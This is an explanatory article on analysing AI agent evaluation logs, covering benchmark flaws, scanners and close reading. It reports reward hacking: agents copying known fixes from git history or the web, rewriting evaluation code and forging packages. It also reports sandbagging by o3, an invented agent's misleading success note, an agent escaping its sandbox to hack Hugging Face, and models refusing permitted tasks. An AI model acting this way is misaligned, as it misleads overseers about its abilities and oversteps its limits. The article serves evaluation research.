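# Reading AI evaluation logs by hand or with language models

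## What an evaluation log contains

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a task, lets it work, and applies a rule to the result. For a model that answers one question at a time, the record is just a prompt and a reply. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it stops, and the software that runs the test records those steps in a log. Evaluators usually publish only the scores, and most of the log goes unread. People in the field disagree about how much that matters and whether humans or language models should do the reading.

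*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record produced by using an AI system. This includes the model's inputs (prompts and instructions), its outputs (replies, reasoning and requests to use a tool), what the tools send back, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the ordered record of one run, meaning one attempt at one task, from the instructions to the final answer. Some evaluators call it a "trace" or "trajectory".

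### One small run from start to finish

The run below is invented, but most of its events have counterparts in real logs. The agent has to fix a bug in a small calendar program. The function that counts the days between two dates is off by one whenever the period includes 29 February.

| Step | What the log records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system message: the agent works alone on a Linux machine, has three tools (a command line, a file editor, a submit button) and may call the model 30 times | Scaffold |
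| 2 | The task: a user's bug report, with an instruction to correct the function and leave the tests alone | Benchmark |
| 3 | Reasoning that leap years are the likely cause, then a command that opens the file; the code comes back | Model, then the benchmark's machine |
| 4 | A command that runs the project's tests; an error comes back, because the machine lacks the testing package | Model, then the benchmark's machine |
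| 5 | An attempt to install the package; another error, because the machine has no internet connection | Model, then the benchmark's machine |
| 6 | A paragraph of plans with no tool call in it; an automatic message urging the agent to carry on | Model, then scaffold |
| 7 | A request for the project's version history; the list includes a later change with the title "fix leap-year count" | Model, then the benchmark's machine |
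| 8 | Reasoning that this change must contain the answer, then a command that copies it into the file | Model |
| 9 | A two-line script that counts the days across one leap day; the right number comes back | Model, then the benchmark's machine |
| 10 | The submission, with a note that the agent traced the fault to the leap-year rule and corrected it | Model |
| Grading | Three tests that used to fail now pass, and the other 14 still pass. Score: 1 | Benchmark |

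The last row comes from the grader, the test, rule or model that turns a run into a pass, a fail or a score. For coding tasks the grader is usually a set of tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Such a grader checks the code and ignores the agent's account of it, which is a strength because an agent can report success it didn't achieve. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database.

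So the score for the invented run shows only that the function now gives the right answer on 17 tests. It omits the missing package, the copied solution and the misleading note at step 10. Suppose a second agent gets the same task. It works out the leap-year rule from the code without looking at the version history, but wastes so many calls on the missing package that it reaches the limit of 30 before saving its correction, and it scores 0. Anyone comparing only the scores would think the first agent was the better debugger, but the transcripts suggest nearly the opposite.

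Averages over many tasks have the same problem. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who run a standard benchmark, see the overall score move by a few percentage points, and have no idea why.

A real log file contains much more than the table. Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. According to *Log Files*, part of UK AISI's documentation, each Inspect log records the task, the model, the settings, the combined results, the number of tokens the model used and any error that stopped the evaluation. (A token is a word or a piece of a word; 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words of English.) The log also lists each run with its input, output, target answer and score. By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response for only the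 first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. An evaluator who discovers a bug in the grader can correct a score later, and Inspect keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason.

### Benchmark, scaffold and model

The right-hand column of the table, which shows the component that produced each part of the log, matters as much as the middle one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and also sorts its contents by component. The benchmark supplies the tasks, the correct solutions and, in the invented run, the machine on which the agent works. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, supplies tools, prompts and feedback, and the model produces everything else.

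A reader who sees only the model's part of the log will misjudge it. Step 6 is an example. In the cybersecurity tests that UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers, the scaffold inserted a "please proceed" message whenever the model's output contained no tool call, and the log filed that message under "user". Someone unfamiliar with the scaffold would think a person was encouraging the agent, when a high count of user messages is a sign that the model keeps failing to use its tools.

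Whether the agent broke a rule by copying the fix in step 8 depends on what the benchmark's designers wrote and what they meant. The instructions told the agent to leave the tests alone but didn't mention the version history. Kirgis and colleagues say more generally that the execution steps may be enough to look for signs of skill, but judging whether an agent cheated also requires the full instructions and constraints. They add that this context can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute some of it, and their contributions can conflict. In one evaluation they cite, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

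The scaffold also affects how well the model does, sometimes by a lot. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), one language model solved 57 of 100 coding tasks in the scaffold mini-SWE-agent but only 22 in SWE-agent. Another model did better in SWE-agent, solving 31 tasks there and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a reader has to find out what the scaffold was doing before crediting or blaming the model alone.

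UK AISI splits each of the model's messages into up to three fields: hidden reasoning, visible commentary, and a tool call. The reasoning, also called chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts or answers. Readers often look there for the model's intentions, as at step 8. But reasoning and commentary may be sparse or missing. Two of the reasoning models in UK AISI's tests scarcely used reasoning tokens even though the evaluators had set reasoning to "high", and another model left its commentary blank in more than three quarters of its messages.

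Logging practice varies just as much. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by what they capture, including inputs and results, reasoning, and permissions, meaning what the agent had authority to do. They warn that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. A log of the invented run could list every command the agent typed without recording whether it was allowed to open the version history.

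### The vocabulary of searching a log

Reward hacking, which comes up often in arguments about logs, is getting a passing score by a route the task's designers did not intend. Copying the fix at step 8 is a mild case. Kirgis and colleagues collect worse ones, including agents that rewrote the evaluation code to report success.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite an example in which the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included a plan to answer physics questions wrongly, on the grounds that doing too well would bring a penalty.

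Evaluators use automated checks called scanners to look for such things across many transcripts. The simplest kind searches for keywords. Dubois and colleagues, for example, searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in cybersecurity transcripts in which models seemed to be refusing the task. The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many different ways. An LLM scanner gives a language model the transcript and a question. When a scanner marks a transcript as containing the behaviour, the mark is called a flag.

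The question needs a rubric, a written procedure for labelling a transcript, whether a person or a scanner applies it. A rubric for copied solutions might allow a "yes" only if the agent opened a later version of the code and used what it found there. The invented run is then a clear yes. A run in which the agent saw the later change and then wrote its own fix is harder to label, and whoever writes the rubric has to settle that case before the counting starts.

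Evaluators measure a scanner's quality with four numbers, which they get by running it on a validation set, a collection of cases that people have already labelled. Kirgis and colleagues provide a small one. They checked 50 tasks from a benchmark that tests agents as airline customer-service staff, and judged 25 of them faulty, for instance because the instructions were ambiguous. They also gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the transcript of a failed run on each task, along with the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked it whether a fault in the task had caused the failure.

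| | GPT-5 flagged the task | GPT-5 did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People judged the task faulty | 23 | 2 |
| People judged the task sound | 12 | 13 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the feature, here 25 of 50, or 50%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of those cases that the scanner flags, 23 of 25, or 92%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the feature that the scanner flags, 12 of 25, or 48%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 23 of 35, or about 66%. All four figures depend on the assumption that people labelled the cases correctly, which is not always safe.

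Recall and precision are easy to confuse, and the difference becomes very large when the behaviour is rare. Precision depends on prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a scanner with the same recall and false positive rate ran over 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contained the behaviour. It would flag about 18 of those 20 and about 470 of the other 980, so fewer than 4 flags in 100 would be right. If the false positive rate were 1% instead of 48%, the scanner would still miss about 2 of the 20, but it would flag only about 10 of the other 980, so roughly 65 flags in 100 would be right.

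### How much there is to read

The invented run would fit on a few pages. The coding-agent runs in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) had a median length of 36,000 tokens, equivalent to more than fifty pages of ordinary prose. UK AISI ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and a run could use up to 2.5 million tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses one evaluation of AI research and development in which agents delegated work to other agents, generating almost 13 million tokens.

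Evaluations can also produce thousands of runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across many benchmarks, collected 21,730 runs containing over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than sixty working years to read them. Some of the text is repeated, because a scaffold typically resends the conversation so far with every new call to the model. Even if nine tenths were repetition, the rest would take six years to read.

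Evaluators have responded to this in three ways, and few use only one. Some rely on the score and work on improving tasks and graders. Kirgis and colleagues, who disagree with this view, sum it up as "a win is a win": an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can succeed. Others want a person to do close reading, which means reading whole transcripts in order, without a fixed checklist. Anthropic has a rule of not taking scores at face value until someone has examined the details of the evaluation and read some of its transcripts. Still others have language models read all the transcripts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds tools for this, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents them as a way for evaluators to find more measurement problems as agents work on longer tasks.

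## Whether scores are enough without the logs

The case for trusting scores without the logs is that designers can fix a flawed test. If an agent can copy an answer from somewhere, they can remove its access to that answer. Once the tasks are sound and the grader checks the right thing, people should be able to understand the score without reading thousands of pages of logs.

SWE-Bench Pro shows how far designers can take this. It is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and its grader also runs hidden tests on the agent's patch (its code changes). In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) overhauled the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on faults that automated audits had flagged. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, another engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89. They also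 cut the agents off from the internet and ran the final tests on a fresh machine, so that tampering outside the patch could not affect the grade. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one agent.

A defender of scores can also deny that an unforeseen route is a fault. Employers pay for fixed bugs, and an engineer who discovers that a colleague has already fixed the bug, and reuses the fix, saves time. On this view, evaluators should not dictate how an agent succeeds, and if they worry about serious mistakes, they should test for those separately.

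Leaderboards rarely repeat their runs, although chance affects the results. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard for agents that try to reproduce scientific results from a paper's code, 47 of the 49 entries rest on a single run, which cost between $2 and $510 in model calls. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each, the task, model and scaffold together left about 65% of the variation in success unexplained, and much of that is presumably luck. Four runs instead of one would halve the error due to luck, while spending the same money on reading transcripts wouldn't reduce it.

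### Three ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues reply that people use scores to make decisions, and those decisions need more than the score. Someone who deploys an agent because it did well on a benchmark assumes that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do the work without causing harm. They read hundreds of logs, compared what they found with other evaluators' reports, and sorted the problems by which assumption they undermine. They call the three groups threats to internal validity, to external validity and to safety evaluation.

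When internal validity fails, a score can be too high or too low. The best-known case of an inflated score comes from SWE-bench, which builds each task from a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. The agent receives the code as it stood before the fix. But in earlier versions of the benchmark, the code came with a git history, the record of every saved change, that included changes made after the bug was reported. An agent could list the later changes, display the one that fixed the bug and apply it with a single command, much as the agent in the invented run did. The copy passed because the hidden tests were written for that fix. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted in late 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents searching the history in this way. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later changes. The research group Epoch AI also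 deletes them and blocks network access, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the test.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, a researcher at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how much this kind of copying affects scores. A language model read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which runs had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Most of these had found it on the public web, and 9% of all runs had found it in the git history. When Jain blocked both routes and ran the benchmark again, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

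Reading transcripts shows how many passes were copied, but measuring how much the copying raised the score takes a rerun with copying blocked. Runs that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, yet closing the routes lowered the score by only 14, so the model could evidently have fixed most of those bugs without help. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with a model that copied solutions from GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them after they blocked the site.

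Evaluators can look for copying without logs, but the results are crude. In a SWE-bench blog post (2025), one of the benchmark's maintainers describes a script that compared submitted patches with the developers' own fixes, ignoring comments. On average, 6.7% of patches on SWE-bench Verified matched exactly. One submission had a match rate of 78.7% because its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. On the right 500, the rate was an ordinary 3.2%. This check would miss a copied fix with one variable renamed, and it may well flag a one-line fix that an agent wrote without copying.

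Scores can also come out too low. A December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains how this happened on CORE-Bench Hard. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three runs produced the same number, the range was almost zero, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Some other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. The researcher Nicholas Carlini noticed these faults after running Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark. The team then checked the agent's answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks, and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%.

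Nobody had noticed these faults when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%, because the grader's treatment of rounding errors doesn't matter for an agent that can't get the code to run. Kirgis and colleagues report a similar problem on HCAST, a collection of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, where a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR revised the wider set of 170 tasks to which many HCAST tasks belong, it changed 53 and removed 15. The usual reasons, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

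A score can be accurate and still predict little about real work, a problem of external validity. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers of three software projects reviewed patches written by agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the patches that passed the tests, often because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards. This is good evidence against relying on the tests but weaker evidence for reading logs, since the reviewers could judge the finished code without knowing how the agent produced it.

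A correct result may contain no trace of harm done in reaching it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents breached that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A grader that checks only whether the task was completed would count all of these as successes.

Much rarer events can matter more. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a benchmark. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same outside organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Six runs in 141,006 is about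 one in 23,500, far too few to noticeably change an average score.

### The airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark whose 50 tasks they checked for faults. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's policy. The study covers 13 models and uses a demanding measure called pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of five independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has tried task *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times and succeeded *c*ᵢ times, the estimate over *T* tasks is

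pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ [ C(*c*ᵢ, 5) ÷ C(*n*ᵢ, 5) ]

where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to pick five attempts out of *a*. An agent that succeeds in 8 attempts out of 10 gets 56 ÷ 252 for that task, or about 0.22, even though its ordinary success rate is 0.8. With only five attempts, a single failure brings the task down to zero. The measure suits customer service, where an airline cares whether the agent gets the same request right every time.

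The researchers began with tasks that might be faulty because all the agents together succeeded less than 5% of the time and the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used the patterns they found to write a rubric, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it, and checked every task by hand. Of the 25 tasks they judged faulty, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. One answer key required a cancellation that the policy prohibited. In another task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

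Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. The arithmetic is less dramatic:

| | Tasks | Average pass^5 | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 50 | 20.8% | 10.4 |
| Without the faulty tasks | 25 | 40.0% | 10.0 |

The agents earned credit equivalent to about ten tasks with or without the 25 faulty tasks, which had contributed less than half a task in total. Removing them therefore barely changed the score's numerator but halved its denominator.

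The doubling therefore isn't evidence that the tasks were faulty. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would have had the same effect, even if those tasks were fair but very hard, and the search had started from tasks with very low success rates. The evidence for the faults is in the individual tasks. If an answer key requires something that the policy forbids, the task is broken whatever its pass rate. A team at Amazon had also checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were among the 25. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the exact 50% figure is open to dispute, but a large share of the benchmark was clearly unsound.

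The study also doesn't show how well the agents would do if someone repaired the faulty tasks. Pass^5 on the full set would be 20% if they consistently failed all 25 and 70% if they consistently passed them. It would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were about as hard as the others, which is possible, but nobody in the study tested it. The CORE-Bench correction is stronger evidence of hidden capability, because there the team accepted particular answers that the agent had given.

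Another result from the same logs doesn't depend on the denominator. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press the agent for something the policy forbids, such as a refund. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the runs in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but the difference would matter a great deal to an airline, because an agent that misunderstands requests costs much less than one that gives money to anyone who insists.

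### Do the objections survive?

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built benchmark would need no log reading, but they argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut. The history of SWE-Bench Pro supports them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but Dan and colleagues later had to repair or drop two thirds of its tasks. Even after they closed the network, some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one. The forgeries worked on the agents' own machines and failed only on the fresh machine used for the final tests.

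New models also exploit weaknesses that older ones did not. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs and counted a violation only where the transcript contained evidence of a deliberate exploit that bore on the grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, but was 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark that gave reasonable results for one model can therefore give badly inflated ones for its successor, though these figures don't rank the models' honesty, because the runs differed in what the agents could reach. Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one recorded route to an answer could leave another open, so they checked their repairs by running fresh attempts and auditing the new passes.

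Developers of better benchmarks read logs too. Dan and colleagues had a language model read failed runs, and it flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed. They still scan transcripts for suspicious downloads, and they inspect patches because a fresh machine can't detect a forgery inside the patch. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer engineering benchmark, language models read every run and people check each reported exploit by hand. The objection is right that the way to fix a leaky test is usually to write a better one, but designers need the logs to learn where the test leaks and whether the fix worked. The developer Poolside found leaks in all four agent benchmarks it used for the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It removed the git history from the affected ones, had an automated judge and people review the runs, and found no significant reward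 hacking.

Critics sometimes underrate the "a win is a win" argument. Finding a fix in a git history takes skill, and a company might want an agent that has it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an evaluation exists to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, so what matters is whether it would also succeed in a different setting. NIST similarly argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant to do. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that stick to the intended task.

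Jain's figures show how large the unfairness can be. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points at both models' highest effort setting. When the models couldn't access the history or the web, the lead was 6 points, so more than half of the apparent progress came from looking up answers.

Whether the shortcut should count depends on whether it will exist when people use the agent in practice. A bug that nobody has fixed has no fix in its project's history, so success by that route doesn't predict success on new bugs. But the fix for a bug in an old version of a public library may be online, and a good engineer would look for it. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow such access for this reason. The objection therefore holds for evaluations meant to measure resourcefulness with everything available, but not for those presented as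 measures of skill at fixing bugs. In either case, readers can't tell from a pass alone which route the agent took.

The suggestion to test for harm separately is also partly right. An evaluator could build a benchmark full of stubborn customers and check the database for improper refunds without reading any transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues got their result from existing runs, which is cheaper, but a dedicated test with more tasks would give a more reliable estimate. But separate tests can't cover harms that nobody thought to test for, and a test for improper refunds would not have revealed the incidents in Anthropic's logs.

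Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs little compared with running the agent, because the agent's model has to process the growing transcript at every step, while an LLM scanner processes it only a few times. They also argue that reading a few logs closely yields more information than extra runs would, though they give no figures for this. The argument holds when a benchmark has undiscovered faults, because more runs reduce random error but not systematic error. Running CORE-Bench Hard a hundred times with its faulty grader would have produced a very precise score that was still about 17 points too low. By comparison, the standard error from a single attempt at each of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

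Once evaluators have dealt with the serious faults, two good agents may differ by only a point or two, and extra runs are then probably more useful than reading logs. A sceptic can also object that an LLM scanner only replaces the grader's mistakes with its own. Kirgis and colleagues respond that recognising one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but GPT-5 raised many false alarms on the airline tasks, and people had to sort out which flags were right. This checking makes reading cost more than the price of model calls suggests. Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours settling 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours of an engineer's time for each.

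## The case for reading transcripts by hand

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro worked on tasks that automated audits had already flagged. Advocates of close reading want people to start reading before anything has been flagged. They argue that a test, metric or rubric can only measure what its author anticipated. Someone reading without a checklist can notice problems that nobody anticipated.

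Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, make this case in *AI Evals*, a collection of questions and answers. They warn that reviewers with a detailed rubric can focus so hard on its items that they overlook everything else. Their example is a customer-support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The agent would pass a check on whether it followed the policy, but someone who read a few of the conversations might realise that the process frustrates customers and the policy needs to change.

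### Choosing what to read

Nobody can read everything, so the method starts with a selection. A random one doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what might be wrong, but a small random batch will probably miss anything rare. Dubois and colleagues suggest also picking runs that look odd from the outside:

| Runs to pick | What may lie behind them |
|---|---|
| Passes that took suspiciously few steps | An unintended shortcut |
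| Runs that ended near a limit on messages or tokens | Faulty tools or a badly designed task |
| Tasks that the same model sometimes passes and sometimes fails | A single decision or accident, which a comparison of two runs can expose |
| Easy tasks failed by a model that solves much harder ones | An obstacle unrelated to skill |
| Scores just above or below the pass mark | A small grading fault that changed the result |

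Both runs of the invented calendar task would qualify, because the first agent passed after using only a few of its 30 calls and the second ran out of calls. Dubois and colleagues also recommend over-sampling rare but important cases. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, those conversations should make up far more than 5% of the transcripts a reader sees.

A sample of unusual transcripts can't show how common a problem is. Even if half of the suspiciously short passes turn out to be copied, copied passes could still be a tiny share of all passes. Husain and Shankar therefore include some random transcripts in every batch. They advise beginners to choose transcripts mostly at random or from clusters of similar ones, and to use targeted methods later, because a classifier that searches for likely failures tends to find the kinds it can already detect.

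### Reading, taking notes and stopping

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full. For others, they accept reading only the start and the end, or the five turns before and after an event of interest. Husain and Shankar advise readers of very long transcripts to focus on the first problem, since it often causes later errors. In the second calendar run, the first problem is the missing package, which leads to the exhausted budget.

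The reader writes free-form notes while reading. Husain and Shankar call this open coding, a term from qualitative social research, and compare it to keeping a journal. The notes should record what went wrong from the user's point of view and leave the cause for later. Husain and Shankar say this produces better notes and lets people get through more material. The reader should also note faults outside the model. For example, if a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should write that down even if the agent has no tool for fetching one.

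The next step, axial coding, groups similar notes into categories and counts them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes how Cemri and colleagues annotated transcripts by hand from more than 200 tasks across seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. Roughly 42% of the failures came from poor specification or system design, such as ambiguous roles, and 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as one agent not passing on information. The categories were useful because they pointed to changes in how the systems were built, and simple adjustments to the prompts were not enough.

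A reader can stop when new transcripts no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing categories. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts as a guide, and more if the reader is still learning from new ones.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether 100 transcripts are enough. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, they sorted 3,211 failed debates between agents into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific failures. They then drew random samples of various sizes and checked which categories turned up. Samples of 50 contained all the broad and narrower categories and, on average, 80.8% of the specific failures. The average share of specific failures rose to 91.9% with 200 transcripts, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000.

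A hundred transcripts would therefore probably contain the main kinds of failure in a collection like this one. The kinds that took longer to appear were extremely rare, and one occurred in only one of the 3,211 transcripts. In a safety test, though, a very rare failure may be the one that matters, as with the six among Anthropic's 141,006 runs. The curve also overstates how quickly a person would find failures, because language models had assigned most of the labels beforehand. It measures how soon a failure appears in the sample, and a reader would still have to notice it. Saturation has a related weakness as a stopping rule, since a tired reader who overlooks failures will also stop finding new ones.

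### What UK AISI found by reading and by counting

UK AISI's study of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts, by Wynne and Ududec, used both reading and counting, so we can compare what each contributed. The 71 tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to attack or take apart a computer system to find and submit a hidden string of text, the flag. The nine models came from two unnamed developers, and UK AISI labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with unlimited guesses per attempt.

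The scores suggested steady progress. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether those figures reflected what the models could do, and they took three approaches:

- They read a selection of transcripts and noted anything striking.
- They described the whole collection by length, type of message and use of tools.
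- They ran targeted checks for particular behaviours, using keyword searches and a language model.

The reading came first and covered failed attempts at ten tasks. B4 and B5 sometimes refused to do the task, and B4 had a strange habit of typing its refusals into the tool for submitting flags. A1, B2 and B3 tended to make an attempt and then give up, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. A1 wrote in an oddly emotional style, and one of its resignation messages began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". A4 wavered between approaches, B1 got stuck repeating the same tool calls and comments, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent.

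The researchers then measured several of the things they had noticed.

| Behaviour | What reading found | What counting added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | B4 and B5 declined tasks | The same stock apology appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's |
| Giving up | A1, B2 and B3 stopped working after a first attempt | On ten unsolved tasks, 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do |
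| Failing to use tools | B2 and B3 often needed the scaffold's automatic "continue" message | B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages |
| Wordiness | A1, B2 and B3 wrote long recaps and plans | These three had a median message length of nearly 1,000 characters, against 100 or fewer for the other models |

Counting also produced findings that aren't in the reading notes. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on one apology. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The tools themselves seem to have worked, since every model called each of them at least once and the logs contained very few malformed calls. The tool problems therefore lay mainly in how the models used them. The readers had described B1 as repetitive, but the checks suggested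 that it also often gave up, and 80% of its tool calls were guesses at the flag.

B4's pass rate was therefore a nearly meaningless measure of skill, because the model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. UK AISI didn't rerun the tests with the refusals fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 would have solved.

Reading could not have produced any of these percentages, and not all of the discoveries strictly required it. Anyone who plotted the lengths of the transcripts would have seen B4's cluster at 800 messages and probably opened one of those transcripts. The discovery about giving up is better evidence for close reading. The researchers noticed while reading that long farewell messages went with fewer tool calls, and only then plotted the two together. Otherwise, they would have had little reason to compare message length with tool use.

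The reading was informal. UK AISI says a stricter procedure would have recorded whether each feature was present or absent, and chosen a sample that could put statistical limits on how common each feature was. UK AISI also had no settled definition of an "issue" in a transcript. One candidate was anything that affects the claims an evaluator can make about a model's capability, and another was a failure that would disappear with slightly more work on the prompts or tools. The initial review covered only failures, so it could not reveal an agent that had passed by an unintended route. The researchers checked that no transcript was short enough to suggest a lucky first guess or a broken grader, but this check would miss a longer shortcut.

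### Why the criteria come after the reading

Writing down the criteria first can make reading stricter, but research on people who grade the output of language models suggests that this is hard to do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automated checks. Most of them worked on a prompt for a language model to pick out the named entities, such as people and companies, in 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, while EvalGen searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

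The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift." Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were.

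People could also agree on the wording of a criterion but interpret it differently. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second. A third participant, puzzling over hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

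Agent logs raise the same difficulty. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that wrote code to read the answers to its task, although the task contained no answers to read. The agent cheated if the rubric judges intent, but not if it defines cheating as using leaked answers. METR counted the case as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but admitted that it wasn't clearly cheating. Probably no one would have decided how to classify such a case before seeing a transcript like this one.

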